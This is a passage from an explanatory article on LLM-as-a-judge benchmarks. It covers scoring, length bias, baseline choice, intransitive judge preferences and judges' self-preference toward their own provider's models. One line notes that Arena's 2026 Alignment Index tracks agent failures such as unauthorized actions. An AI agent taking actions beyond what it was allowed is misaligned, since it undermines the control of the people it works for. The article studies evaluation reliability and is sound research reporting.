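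Arena-Hard also reports a 95% confidence interval for each score. The program randomly resamples the existing judgments 100 times, recalculates the scores each time, and takes the range that contains 95% of the results. On the first leaderboard, Claude 3 Sonnet scored 46.8 (44.7 to 49.0) and Claude 3 Haiku scored 41.5 (38.7 to 44.0). These intervals do not overlap, so the benchmark separates the two models. It does not separate Haiku from Llama-3-70B, which scored 41.1.

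This kind of separation was one of Arena-Hard's main goals, because developers often compare versions of a model that differ only slightly. The benchmark separated 87.4% of pairs among 20 leading models, compared with 83.2% for AlpacaEval with length control and 22.6% for MT-Bench. But a narrow interval only means that the judge would probably give a similar result on similar prompts. The interval would be just as narrow if the judge always favored long answers.

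WildBench turns each verdict into a reward. The tested model gets 1 if its answer is much better than the baseline's, 0.5 if it is slightly better, 0 for a tie, −0.5 if it is slightly worse and −1 if it is much worse. WildBench then averages the rewards over all tasks and baselines and multiplies the result by 100.

Before averaging, the program can apply a rule against length bias. If the judge considers one answer slightly better, and that answer is more than K characters longer than the other, the verdict becomes a tie, even when the longer answer is the baseline's. Lin and colleagues tried K values of 100, 200, 500 and 1,000, as well as no limit, and chose 500 because it gave the highest correlation with human votes. Visitors to the leaderboard could also set their own K, such as a lower one if they preferred short answers.

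Suppose the judge finds the long apple answer slightly better than the brief one. It is nearly four times as long but only 180 characters longer, so it still wins when K is 500 but ties when K is 100. The higher threshold makes more sense for WildBench's own tasks, where many models write about 3,000 characters per answer.

The rule is simple but crude. It cancels a slight win even when a useful extra step made the longer answer better. It never changes a verdict of "much better", even if length helped produce that verdict. A model's answer can also be up to 500 characters longer than its opponent's without penalty. With all three baselines, a K of 500 raised the correlation with human ratings only from 0.973 to 0.976 across 14 models, which is too little to show that the rule helps.

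As further evidence that WildBench is robust to length bias, Lin and colleagues point out that Llama-2-70B and Llama-3-70B both write answers of nearly 3,000 characters but rank 33rd and 5th out of 40. Length alone therefore doesn't determine the ranking, but a developer might still be able to raise either model's rank by making its answers longer.

The table compares the three designs. The Arena-Hard column describes the first version.

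| | AlpacaEval 2.0 | Arena-Hard | WildBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions | 805 from five public test sets | 500 from Chatbot Arena | 1,024 from WildChat |
| Most common content | Requests for information | Coding and debugging | A mix close to WildChat's |
| Baseline | GPT-4 Turbo | GPT-4-0314 | GPT-4 Turbo, Claude 3 Haiku and Llama-2-70B |
| Judge | GPT-4 Turbo | GPT-4 Turbo | GPT-4 Turbo |
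| Judge's output | One token, read as a probability | Its own answer, a comparison and one of five verdicts | An analysis based on a checklist and one of five verdicts |
| Score | Average preference probability | Bradley–Terry strength, converted to a win rate | Average reward, from −100 to 100 |
| Treatment of length | Length-controlled win rate | Optional style control | Slight wins become ties if the winner is over 500 characters longer |
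| Cost per model | Under $10 | $20 to $25 | $15 to $20 |

### Where the benchmarks stand in late 2026

Work on AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard seems to have stopped. In August 2026, OpenTrain, a site that tracks the code behind research papers, showed that AlpacaEval's code had not changed for almost a year. The data on LMArena's *Arena-Hard-Auto* page was last changed on May 1, 2025. The judgments from Arena-Hard's first version have been reused as research data, and Stanford AIMS Lab's *Arena-Hard-Auto* page offers them for 72 models.

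Researchers who test new methods on Arena-Hard 2.0 do not all run it the same way. For the creative writing prompts, *SPARD* (2026), a paper on training methods, uses GPT-4o as the judge and OpenAI's o1 as the baseline. *Creative Generation via Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) has a judge grade each answer from 1 to 10 for creativity, relevance and language, without comparing it to a baseline's answer. Their scores are not meaningfully comparable, even though both papers use the name Arena-Hard.

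*SPARD* cites a 98.6% correlation with human rankings in support of version 2.0 of the benchmark, but Li and colleagues measured that figure in 2024 using the first version's prompts, judge and baseline, and after correcting both the benchmark's ranking and the human one for style.

Much of the evaluation of newly released models now happens on Arena's own live leaderboards. In November 2025, LMArena's *Leaderboard Changelog* announced an Expert category for the most difficult prompts from real users. Only 5.5% of prompts qualify, compared with about a third for the older Hard category. By October 2026, the changelog listed new models on separate leaderboards for text, images, web development and agents. That month Arena introduced an Alignment Index, which uses real agent sessions to track failures such as unauthorized actions. AlpacaEval, Arena-Hard and WildBench can't detect these failures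 because they test only written answers.

Live leaderboards need many users and take time, so they are little help to a developer who wants to compare twenty versions of a model in an afternoon. AlpacaEval's makers recommend it for this kind of work, but on the PyPI page for the *alpaca-eval* package they warn against using it in place of human evaluation for important decisions, such as whether to release a model.

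## How the choice of baseline and judge changes the ranking

A benchmark with a single baseline never compares the tested models with one another. If the judge prefers model A to the baseline and the baseline to model B, the benchmark ranks A above B. This ranking assumes that the judge's preferences are transitive, meaning that it would also prefer A to B.

A judge can break this rule on a single instruction. Suppose three models answer the apple question, one with the brief lemon juice answer, one with the long version and one with the salt water answer. The judge might prefer the long answer to the brief one because it gives reasons, the brief one to the salt water because it covers storage too, and the salt water to the long answer because it gets to the point. Each verdict is reasonable, but together they form a cycle, and the choice of baseline determines which answer comes first:

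| Baseline | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brief answer | Long | Brief | Salt water |
| Long answer | Salt water | Long | Brief |
| Salt water answer | Brief | Salt water | Long |

### How often preferences are inconsistent

Xu and colleagues looked for such cases on AlpacaEval. They picked four sets of three models, some close in strength and some far apart, and had GPT-4 Turbo compare each pair on the benchmark's instructions. The three preferences were inconsistent with one another on 4% to 8% of instructions, most often when all three models were about equally good. With GPT-3.5 as the judge, the figure was 21% to 23%.

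Most of these cases were not full cycles. Xu and colleagues treated any preference probability between 0.475 and 0.525 as a tie, and they counted cases where the judge rated A equal to B and B equal to C but preferred A to C. *TrustJudge* (2025) lists such contradictions separately from cycles, which makes sense because rounding alone can produce them. If the probability is 0.52 for A over B and 0.52 for B over C, the Bradley–Terry model predicts 0.54 for A over C, so even a consistent judge would produce two ties and a win. Without the rule for ties, Xu and colleagues found cycles on only 0.25% to 2.9% of instructions with GPT-4 Turbo and on 2% or fewer with GPT-3.5.

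Position bias accounts for many of the inconsistencies. In the set with the three closest models, swapping the order of the answers reversed at least one of GPT-4 Turbo's preferences on 588 of 805 instructions. Of these 588, 67 had inconsistent preferences, compared with 1 of the other 217. Order affected GPT-3.5's preferences on more than 96% of instructions.

Letting the judge reason before its verdict reduced position bias but raised the number of instructions on which it was inconsistent from 68 to 153. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) also reports that reasoning made pairwise preferences more accurate but less transitive. A judge can therefore be consistent without being good. For example, a judge that always picked the longer answer would never produce a cycle, because length puts all answers in a single order. Xu and colleagues suspect that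 fixed biases of this kind explain why GPT-3.5 produced so few full cycles.

The cycles mostly cancel out over many instructions. When Xu and colleagues averaged the preferences for each pair of 20 models, they found no cycle in the models' overall results. A cycle appeared only when they kept a single judgment per instruction, with the answers in random order. In that case, Qwen1.5-72B beat Yi-34B, which beat Claude 3 Opus, which beat Qwen1.5-72B.

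The ranking still depended on the baseline. Xu and colleagues used each of the 20 models as the baseline in turn, and only 20% of the models had the same rank in all 20 rankings. On average, 61% of models had the same rank in any two rankings.

Rankings can change with the baseline even without a cycle, because a benchmark ranks models by how often they beat the baseline, and win rates against different baselines are not fully consistent. GPT-4 Turbo won 50% of the time against GPT-4o, so the two tie if GPT-4o is the baseline. Against Claude 3 Opus, GPT-4 Turbo won 72% of the time and GPT-4o won 68%, so GPT-4 Turbo leads by four points if Claude 3 Opus is the baseline. Such differences can change the order of models that are close in strength.

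The 20% figure somewhat overstates the problem, because a model that moves one place counts as much as one that moves ten. A model that rises five places also pushes five others down by one.

### Comparing every model with every other

Xu and colleagues address this with a round-robin tournament, which compares every model with every other model and uses the Bradley–Terry model to turn the results into one ranking. No single opponent then has a special influence. The table shows the Kendall correlation with Chatbot Arena's ranking and, in brackets, how many of the 190 pairs of models were in a different order.

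| Method | Without length control | With length control |
|---|---|---|
| One baseline | 0.632 (35) | 0.821 (17) |
| Round-robin | 0.684 (30) | 0.863 (13) |

The round-robin corrected the order of four or five pairs, while length control corrected 17 or 18. A round-robin can't do much about length bias, because a judge that favors long answers favors them against every opponent. But the comparison slightly favors length control, because Xu and colleagues used a version of Arena's ranking that was also corrected for style.

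A round-robin also requires far more judging. To add a twentieth model to a ranking of 19, the judge must compare it with 19 opponents instead of one. Xu and colleagues therefore tested SWIM, a tournament that requires fewer comparisons. SWIM first pairs a new model with a random opponent and estimates the new model's strength from the result. It then repeatedly pairs the new model with the opponent closest to it in estimated strength, updating the estimate each time. The twentieth model needs only five opponents, and the rankings matched Arena's almost as well as those from the full round-robin.

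### Why mediocre baselines work best

Some models make better baselines than others. In *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection*, Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues (2026) tested 22 models as baselines, or "anchors", on the 750 prompts of Arena-Hard 2.0. Five judges compared all 231 pairs of models on every prompt, for a total of 866,250 comparisons. For each judge, the researchers worked out the ranking that each model would have produced as the baseline, then compared it with that judge's round-robin ranking and with Arena's human ranking.

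The strongest and weakest models made the worst baselines. OpenAI's o3, the strongest of the 22 models, beat all the others on about 500 of the 750 prompts. Since every tested model lost on those prompts, the judge's verdicts there did little to separate them. A very weak baseline has the opposite problem, because almost every model beats it.

Don-Yehiya and colleagues measure this effect with a quantity they call informativeness. A prompt is informative about two models if the judge gives them different verdicts against the baseline. The informativeness of a baseline is the share of such cases among all prompts and all pairs of models:

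informativeness = informative cases / (number of prompts × number of pairs)

Twenty-one tested models form 210 pairs. If the baseline beats all 21 on a prompt, none of the pairs is informative. If 10 models beat the baseline and 11 lose, 10 × 11 = 110 pairs (52%) are informative. Arena-Hard's five verdicts can raise this share, because a narrow loss and a heavy loss count as different verdicts.

The table gives some of the results with DeepSeek-V3 as the judge. The last two columns are Kendall correlations.

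| Baseline | Informativeness (%) | With the round-robin ranking | With the human ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 61.1 | 0.948 | 0.486 |
| Qwen3-32B | 59.0 | 0.905 | 0.581 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 57.8 | 0.957 | 0.514 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 50.9 | 0.827 | 0.448 |
| o3 | 45.5 | 0.818 | 0.324 |
| Average of all 22 | | 0.901 | 0.480 |

Arena-Hard 2.0's actual baseline, o3-mini, is the most informative of the 22, but its correlation with the human ranking is only average. Informativeness measures only how much the verdicts vary, so a judge that chose at random could score high on it. Don-Yehiya and colleagues found that more informative baselines usually came closer to the round-robin ranking (R² = 0.59), but that ranking comes from the same judge and has the same biases.

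The researchers repeated the test with 11 models on AlpacaEval. With Mixtral 8x22B, a middling model, as the baseline, the ranking had a correlation of 0.964 with the round-robin ranking. The correlation was 0.782 with a preview version of GPT-4 Turbo as the baseline and 0.600 with Falcon 40B, the worst baseline. AlpacaEval's own baseline is also a preview version of GPT-4 Turbo, and it was one of the strongest models in Xu and colleagues' study. The round-robin may therefore have helped Xu and colleagues partly because it replaced a poor baseline.

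In Don-Yehiya and colleagues' results, a round-robin was hardly better than a typical baseline at matching the human ranking. With DeepSeek-V3 as the judge, it scored 0.495, while single baselines averaged 0.480. The difference was even smaller for two other judges, and with the smallest judge, Qwen3-8B, the round-robin did slightly worse than the average baseline. Its main advantage here was avoiding the loss of agreement with the human ranking that a baseline like o3 can cause.

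### How many prompts a comparison needs

Informativeness also affects how many prompts a benchmark needs. Suppose a developer wants to show that model A is better than model B, and A gets the better verdict on 55% of the informative prompts. A sign test ignores the other prompts and checks whether A's share is further above 50% than chance would explain. Don-Yehiya and colleagues allow a 5% risk of a false alarm and require an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. The standard approximation for the number of informative prompts is

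n = ((1.645 × 0.5 + 0.842 × √(0.55 × 0.45)) / 0.05)² ≈ 617

The values 1.645 and 0.842 come from the normal distribution and correspond to the 5% and the 80%, and 0.05 is A's lead over an even split. If only 45% of prompts are informative, as with o3, the developer needs 617 / 0.45, or about 1,370 prompts. If 61% are informative, as with o3-mini, the developer needs about 1,010. Both numbers exceed the 750 prompts in Arena-Hard 2.0.

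Larger differences take far fewer prompts to detect. If A gets the better verdict on 60% of informative prompts, 153 informative prompts are enough, or about 340 prompts in total with o3 as the baseline. Arena-Hard 2.0 can therefore show that one model is clearly better than another, but it may miss a small improvement between two versions of the same model.

A test that also considers the size of each difference needs fewer prompts. For a 55% share and an average informativeness of 54%, Don-Yehiya and colleagues estimate that it needs 930 prompts instead of 1,143, which is still more than the benchmark has.

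As the researchers increased the number of prompts from 50 to 750, the average baseline's correlation with the human ranking rose until it nearly matched the round-robin's at around 600 prompts. With o3 as the baseline, the correlation stayed far below the round-robin's.

### Self-preference and the choice of judge

The judge often comes from the same developer as some of the models it ranks. Many judges show self-preference, meaning they favor their own answers more than the answers' quality merits.

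In an early check on AlpacaEval, Dubois and colleagues ranked five models with three different judges. The table shows the length-controlled win rates of four models against the fifth, GPT-4 Turbo, which scores 50 with every judge because it is the baseline.

| Judge | Claude 3 Opus | Mistral Large | GPT-4 (June 2023) | GPT-3.5 Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 40.4 | 32.7 | 30.2 | 19.3 |
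| Claude 3 Opus | 43.3 | 28.2 | 20.5 | 16.7 |
| Mistral Large | 47.5 | 45.5 | 34.3 | 28.9 |

All three judges ranked the five models in the same order, and neither Claude 3 Opus nor Mistral Large ranked itself first. The gaps between models varied a lot by judge. Claude 3 Opus led Mistral Large by 15 points when Claude 3 Opus was the judge, but by only 2 when Mistral Large was. The order was stable partly because most of the models were far apart in quality.

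Newer judges do not always rank models in the same order. Han and Kim (2026), in *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, had five judges compare the answers from 4,000 Chatbot Arena contests between nine models, all with human votes from 2025. The contests compared the models directly with each other, so no baseline could affect the result.

Han and Kim compared a judge's scores with the human votes to test whether the judge favored its own provider. The last column of the table shows how many percentage points of extra support the judge gave its own provider's models, relative to the average for other providers.

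| Judge | Kendall correlation with the human ranking | Extra support for its own provider |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.89 | −13.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.89 | +19.3 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.67 | +17.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.67 | +12.9 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.17 | −3.9 |

A correlation of 0.89 means that the judge and the voters disagreed on the order of 2 of the 36 pairs of models, and a correlation of 0.17 means that they disagreed on 15. GPT-6 Luna's correlation may be low because Han and Kim ran it with reasoning turned off. It strongly favored Anthropic's models but did not favor OpenAI's.

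A judge's bias toward its own provider's models doesn't always change the ranking much. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite had the strongest such bias, yet its ranking was very close to the human one. Voters had already put Gemini 2.5 Pro first, so the bias could not raise it further. But Claude Opus 4, which voters placed seventh, rose to fourth under the Opus and Sonnet judges.

### When self-preference is a bias

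A judge may prefer its own answers because they really are better. If it prefers them 70% of the time and another model's 50% of the time, these figures alone do not show bias. But if other judges prefer the first judge's answers only 60% of the time, the 10-point difference needs an explanation. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) recommends this kind of comparison, which keeps the answers the same and changes only the judge.

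*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) reports that, in a test on medical questions, judges ranked answers from their own model family 1.27 places higher than judges from other families did. The researchers also removed the grading criteria from the prompt, in case the criteria rewarded a familiar style, and seven of the eight judges still favored their own answers. Arena (2026) compared judges with human voters and found that judges preferred their own responses 70% more often than people did.

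Other judges and human voters can be wrong too, so tasks with checkable answers provide a stronger test of self-preference. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, found that much of the self-preference of stronger models was justified because their answers were better, but the models still tended to favor their own answers when these were wrong. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) also accounts for answer quality and reports less self-preference in larger models. Earlier studies often found the opposite, perhaps because they did not separate bias from better answers.

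Judges differ so much in how they rate their own answers that no standard correction would suit them all. *UDA* (2025) reports that on Arena-Hard, some judges rated their own answers up to 90% higher than other judges did, while others rated theirs up to 38% lower.

Judges may favor their own answers partly because they recognize them. *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (2024) reports that models such as GPT-4 could often tell their own text from that of other models and people. When the researchers fine-tuned models, self-preference rose and fell with this ability. In *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*, Mahbub and Feng (2026) weakened self-preference by replacing a few words in the answers with synonyms, but it recovered when they removed differences in style more thoroughly. Judges may therefore also respond to something beyond the wording, such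 as which points an answer includes.

*Preference Leakage* (Li et al., 2026) found that judges also favored models trained on data from the judge or a related model, so leaving the judge's own answers out of the benchmark is not enough to prevent this favoritism. Developers often train models on text from other models, and an evaluator may not know which of the tested models have such a connection to the judge.

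Combining several judges can reduce the influence of any one judge, but it does not guarantee a better ranking. In Han and Kim's study, a majority vote of all five judges reached a Kendall correlation of 0.78 with the human ranking, while the two best judges reached 0.89. Those two judges came from different providers. Both matched the voters on 22 of the 23 pairs of models for which people had a clear preference, and both got the same pair wrong, so comparing their answers could not reveal the mistake.

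Collecting more verdicts from a biased judge does not help much. Han and Kim repeatedly drew samples of up to 100 verdicts for each pair of models. On 16 of the 23 pairs, GPT-6 Luna's verdicts did not settle on the human preference at any sample size. Han and Kim suggest collecting a small set of human judgments on the task at hand to find out which judge is suitable.

Don-Yehiya and colleagues argue that the baseline should be chosen as carefully as the judge. In their study, the best and worst judges differed by 0.18 in how well their round-robin rankings correlated with the human ranking. For a given judge, the best and worst baselines differed by roughly 0.2 to 0.3. This comparison somewhat exaggerates the importance of the baseline, because a set of 22 baselines is more likely to include an extreme case than a set of five judges. The worst baseline for all five judges was o3.

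### When to keep a single baseline

Cost is the most obvious reason to keep a single baseline. Ranking 22 models takes 21 pairings with one baseline and 231 with a round-robin. This matters less now that short verdicts are cheap. Han and Kim paid about $157 for 60,000 of them. At that price, a round-robin of 22 models on 750 prompts, with each pair in both orders, would cost about $900, and a single baseline about $80. Judges that write long analyses cost more, and a developer who tests new versions every day would pay repeatedly.

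A single baseline also keeps existing win rates fixed when a new model is added, as long as the judge and the baseline stay the same. In a round-robin, each new model adds results for all the others, and their estimated strengths may shift. A win rate of 60% against a known model is also easier to understand than a strength on an abstract scale.

Dubois and colleagues' statistical model for length control estimates the strength of each tested model. They use it to predict the win rate between any two models on the leaderboard, so a reader can see what the ranking would look like with a different baseline. But the method calculates each prediction from differences in strength, so it assumes transitivity and cannot show where the judge's preferences violate it. In Xu and colleagues' example, it would miss the gap between the expected 68% and the actual 72%.

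A small comparison often doesn't need an outside baseline. A developer who has improved an existing model can compare the new version directly with the old one. With three models, comparing every pair takes three pairings, the same number as comparing each with an outside baseline.

For a larger ranking, Don-Yehiya and colleagues recommend a baseline from the middle of the group and a small trial before the full evaluation. With at least eight models, ten random prompts were enough to estimate how informative each of the 22 possible baselines was, with a correlation above 0.91. The trial also reliably identified the worst choices. Adding more baselines also helps, but less than avoiding a bad one. In this test, single baselines had an average correlation of 0.92 with the round-robin ranking, compared with 0.82 for o3.

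As models improve, a baseline chosen from the middle of the group falls toward the bottom, and the benchmark's designers eventually have to replace it. Replacing it ends the stable scale that was one of the main reasons for having a single baseline. If the designers have kept the older models' answers, they can preserve some continuity by comparing those answers with the new baseline's.

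## What counts as length bias

A judge has a length bias only if it prefers longer answers more than some standard justifies. Longer answers tend to cover more steps and exceptions, so a careful reader may well choose them more than half the time. Researchers use three standards: what human raters prefer, what the content merits when length is ignored, and what the instruction asks for.

### What people prefer

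Under the human standard, a judge has length bias if it favors longer answers more than people do. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 100 questions from Chatbot Arena. A language model rewrote an answer to each question to make it longer, then rewrote the longer version to make it shorter. The study compared these two rewrites because a judge might react to other traces of rewriting if only one version had been rewritten. Three people chose between the two versions of each answer, and the majority choice was taken as the human preference.

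The skew is the share of pairs in which the judge prefers the longer version, and it should be close to the share for people. The miscalibration rate is the share of pairs in which the judge disagrees with the human majority. Skew alone can be misleading. If people and a judge each choose the longer version in 60 of 100 pairs, their skew is identical, but they may disagree on as many as 80 pairs.

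A simpler test uses pairs that people have rated as ties. *AudioJudge* (2025), a study of models that judge spoken answers, selected ties in which one transcript was at least five tokens longer than the other. Every model tested preferred the longer answers.

Using human ratings as the standard doesn't require a theory of what makes an answer good, but it can't reveal a weakness that people and automatic judges share. If hurried raters favor long answers, a judge that favors them equally counts as unbiased.

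### What the content merits

Length bias is usually defined by the second standard, as a preference for a longer answer beyond what its content merits. To apply this standard, researchers try to change an answer's length without changing its content. For example, *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025) prompts a model to add relevant but redundant sentences.

Added words can be padding or elaboration. Padding obviously adds no content, like "Great question! I'm happy to help you with that." Elaboration looks substantial, whether or not it adds content. "Take some lemon juice and apply it carefully to the whole of the exposed surface" sounds more thorough than "Rub the cut side with lemon juice", but it gives the same advice. Adding "because the acid hinders the enzyme" is also elaboration, but it gives the reader a reason for the advice. A judge can often spot padding easily, but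 to detect empty elaboration it has to compare the content of the two answers.

It is difficult to lengthen an answer without adding content. One short answer in Bharadwaj and colleagues' examples says that regular exercise improves cardiovascular health, strengthens muscles and reduces stress. The longer version mentions jogging, a daily minimum of 30 minutes and the stress hormone cortisol. Someone who wants to start exercising might find the daily minimum useful, so a preference for the longer version is not clear evidence of bias.

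The content standard is easier to apply when one answer is correct and the other is not. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tested five reward models, whose scores are used to train other models, on grade-school mathematics problems. AllenAI-Llama-8B picked the correct solution over an incorrect one 81.2% of the time when the correct solution was concise, but only 56.2% when it was verbose. Three others also did worse when the correct solution was verbose. DeBERTa showed the opposite pattern, with 49.5% for concise correct solutions and 83.7% for verbose ones. Length can therefore lower an answer's score as well as raise it. But when both solutions are correct, a different criterion is needed to decide which is better.

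### What the instruction asks for

When the user specifies a length, an answer of the wrong length is worse. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, four models had to summarize 200 articles in a given number of words. About 60% of GPT-OSS-120b's first drafts came within 10% of the target, compared with 7% of GLM-4.5-Air's. A judge that marks down an overlong summary in such a test is following the user's instruction.

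Most users don't specify a length, so researchers have to infer it. Borisov, Gröger and colleagues (2026), in *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?*, collected 304 prompts for which a short answer is clearly enough, such as "What is the capital of Australia?" For each one they wrote a minimal sufficient answer, the shortest that is still correct and clear. They then measured how far a model's answer exceeded it:

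excess length = max(0, characters in the answer − characters in the minimal answer)

If the minimal answer is "Canberra", a 208-character answer has an excess of 200 characters. "Sydney" is wrong but has an excess of zero, because the formula measures length separately from correctness.

Borisov and colleagues revised or removed prompts when reviewers kept disagreeing about the minimal answer. This makes their standard precise, but only for a narrow range of requests. The apple question would probably not qualify, because reviewers could disagree about whether a minimal answer needs to mention the fridge.

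### Six hard cases

The content and instruction standards can lead to different judgments of the same pair of answers. The table applies both standards to six cases. The question is how to stop a cut apple from going brown in the first five cases, and whether a cut apple can be frozen in the last.

| Longer answer | Shorter answer | Better by content alone | Better by the instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
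| The brief answer pasted three times | The brief answer once | Neither | Shorter |
| The brief answer with a friendly introduction | The brief answer | Neither | Shorter, slightly |
| The same advice in more elaborate words | The brief answer | Neither | Shorter, slightly |
| The advice with correct reasons | The brief answer | Longer | Depends on the reader |
| The brief answer | The brief answer, cut off before the fridge | Longer | Longer |
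| "Yes", followed by four correct paragraphs on freezing fruit | "Yes." | Longer | Shorter |

If quality depends only on content, a judge that prefers one copy of the pasted answer to three would count as biased against length, because three copies contain the same advice as one. Few people would call that preference a bias. One solution is to count ease of reading as part of an answer's quality, but then length is no longer entirely separate from merit.

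*Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) combined two of these cases in one experiment. In 50 expansion pairs, a model had lengthened the answers from an average of 64 words to 178 without adding new facts. In 25 truncation pairs, a program had cut a full answer to about 40% of its length. A judge that scores only length would choose the longer answer in both sets. If it scores content instead, it would choose the complete answer over the truncated one, but call the expansion pairs ties or slightly prefer the shorter answers.

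The truncation pairs cannot reveal length bias on their own, because judges with and without the bias would both choose the complete answer. All five judges that Soumik tested chose it at least 88% of the time, but only three of them favored the longer answers in the expansion pairs. In 16 of the 50 expansion pairs, however, the supposed expansion was shorter than the original. The model had evidently not just added words, so the two answers may also have differed in content.

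*Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* (Hu, Song and colleagues, 2024) gives a real example of the yes-or-no case, in which the instruction was to decide whether a tweet was offensive. GPT-4 preferred a reply of roughly 600 words to one of roughly 200, while people preferred the shorter reply. By the instruction standard, even 200 words is a lot for a question that could be answered "yes" or "no".

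### Why detail wins and repetition loses

Hu and colleagues wanted to know why judges prefer longer answers. They propose that an answer's quality, as a judge perceives it, has two parts:

quality ∝ desirability + information mass

Desirability is the probability that the judge finds the answer acceptable. It depends on qualities such as correctness, consistency and tone, but by definition not on length. Information mass is the amount of information in the answer, which usually grows with length.

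To test this, the researchers had GPT-4 Turbo answer AlpacaEval's instructions in several ways and then judge each version against its ordinary answers, so an unchanged answer would score 50%. In the first experiment, they varied desirability and kept the measured amount of information roughly constant. In the second, they asked only for more or less detail.

| Version | How the researchers made it | Win rate against the ordinary answers |
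|---|---|---|
| Copy-paste | Repeated the ordinary answer three times | Below 50% |
| Verbose | Asked for trivia and unrelated anecdotes | Far below 50% |
| Biased, inconsistent, illogical or toxic | Asked for each fault in a separate prompt | Far below 50% |
| Relevant or logical | Asked for a focus on the core question, or for clear reasoning | Above 50% |
| Concise | Asked for only the most crucial points | 16.0% |
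| Detailed | Asked for thorough coverage of all relevant aspects | 65.8% |

In this account, repetition loses because it adds no information and makes the answer less coherent, while relevant detail wins because it adds information without making the answer less acceptable. The verbose answers lost because they went off topic, so GPT-4 Turbo was clearly not choosing answers by length alone.

A weaker judge may come closer to doing so. When Hu and colleagues used Llama-3-8B as the judge, the pasted answers had a much higher win rate. The results with Llama-3-70B were similar to GPT-4 Turbo's.

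The researchers also asked 25 technology workers who knew language models well to compare some of the answers. The detailed version won 61.6% of their comparisons with the ordinary answers, and the concise version won only 10.8%. GPT-4 Turbo's judgments gave both versions higher win rates than the human judgments did, by 4 points for the detailed version and 5 points for the concise one. Measured against human preferences, these two results do not show a consistent bias towards length. However, people who work with language models may value thoroughness more than most users do.

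### Whether the two parts add up

In the formula, a judge adds desirability and information. If this is right, enough extra information can make up for low desirability. Suppose a correct, brief answer has a desirability of 0.9 and an information mass of 0.5, while a detailed answer that recommends storing the apple in the oven has 0.3 and 1.2. The sums are 1.4 and 1.5, so the judge would prefer the oven answer. If the judge multiplied the two instead, the products would be 0.45 and 0.36, and the judge would prefer the correct answer. Multiplying seems more plausible here, since detailed instructions for doing the wrong thing are of little use.

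The experiments cannot distinguish these possibilities because they mostly change one part at a time, and under both formulas quality rises when either part does. A better test would compare four versions of each answer: sound and brief, sound and detailed, faulty and brief, and faulty and detailed. If quality is the sum of the two parts, detail should improve faulty answers as much as it improves sound ones.

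Hu and colleagues tried a prompt that asked for detail, relevance and logic together. It raised GPT-4 Turbo's win rate to 70.2%, compared with 65.8% for a prompt that asked only for detail. This suggests both parts matter, but it does not show how a judge combines them.

The prompts also didn't separate the two parts cleanly. The prompt for relevant answers included instructions to dive deeply into the core issues and explore related aspects, which encourages more detail. The prompt for detailed answers included instructions to cover all relevant aspects, which may make an answer more complete and therefore more acceptable.

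A test with answers of different lengths reveals another difficulty. Hu and colleagues asked GPT-4 Turbo to answer AlpacaEval's instructions within five ranges of length, then compared the results with its ordinary answers, which averaged 364 words:

| Average words | Measured information (average per answer) | Win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 146 | 0.506 | 20.7 |
| 355 | 0.576 | 47.3 |
| 541 | 0.605 | 62.6 |
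| 708 | 0.622 | 71.2 |
| 913 | 0.635 | 67.0 |

The win rate rises with length up to about 700 words and then falls, although the measured information keeps increasing. The researchers' explanation is that very long answers can become less desirable, for example because they are less consistent. That is reasonable, but it means that desirability is not independent of length in practice. It also makes the theory hard to refute, because any loss by a longer answer can be attributed to lower desirability unless desirability is measured separately from the win rate.

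### Whether entropy measures useful information

To measure information, Hu and colleagues used entropy, a mathematical measure of variety. They followed earlier work on "matrix entropy", which applies a formula by the mathematician John von Neumann to a text's token embeddings. One can picture each embedding as an arrow pointing in some direction. The entropy depends on how evenly the arrows are spread over different directions:

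H = −(λ₁ log λ₁ + λ₂ log λ₂ + …)

Each λ is the share of the total spread that lies along one of several perpendicular directions, and the shares add up to 1. If all the arrows point the same way, that direction has a share of 1 and the entropy is 0. If they divide equally between two perpendicular directions, each share is 0.5 and the entropy is log 2, or about 0.69 with natural logarithms.

Pasting an answer three times therefore adds no information by this measure. Three copies contain three times as many arrows in every direction, so each direction's share stays the same. In practice, an embedding also depends on context, so the copies' embeddings may not match exactly.

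But text can add variety without being useful. A paragraph on the history of lemon growing would add new directions to the apple answer, and so would advice to store the apple in the oven. An explanation of why lemon juice works may have no value to somebody who only wants to pack a lunch. The formula does not account for whether a statement is true, or whether the reader needed it or already knew it.

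Entropy therefore supports only the conclusion that judges tend to prefer answers with more varied content, as long as the answers stay relevant and coherent. This conclusion is narrower than the term "information mass" suggests, and it leaves open whether judges prefer the right amount of detail. A judge that rewarded every new fact, including facts the user did not want, would still have a length bias by the instruction standard.

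### Whether people share the preference

In AlpacaFarm's human data, people chose the longer of two answers 62% of the time, and the simulated raters did so 64% of the time. Relative to the human rate, the simulated raters had a very small length bias. But they agreed with the majority of three people on only 65% of pairs, so they often disagreed with people about individual answers despite the similar rates. The simulated pool also included one rater told to prefer long answers and another told to prefer short ones, so its 64% rate does not show how a single ordinary judge would behave.

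HREF points the other way. Always choosing the shorter answer agreed with people 53.2% of the time, but always choosing the longer one, as Lyu and colleagues found, agreed only 43.1% of the time. The preference varied by task:

| Task | Agreement when always choosing the shorter answer (%) | Agreement when always choosing the longer answer (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Questions about a given text | 65.6 | 28.3 |
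| Open questions | 61.6 | 33.3 |
| Summarizing | 56.6 | 40.5 |
| Writing new text | 49.0 | 49.1 |
| Rewriting | 45.5 | 52.6 |
| Brainstorming | 43.8 | 50.1 |
| Combining several documents | 42.8 | 54.8 |
| All 11 tasks | 53.2 | 43.1 |

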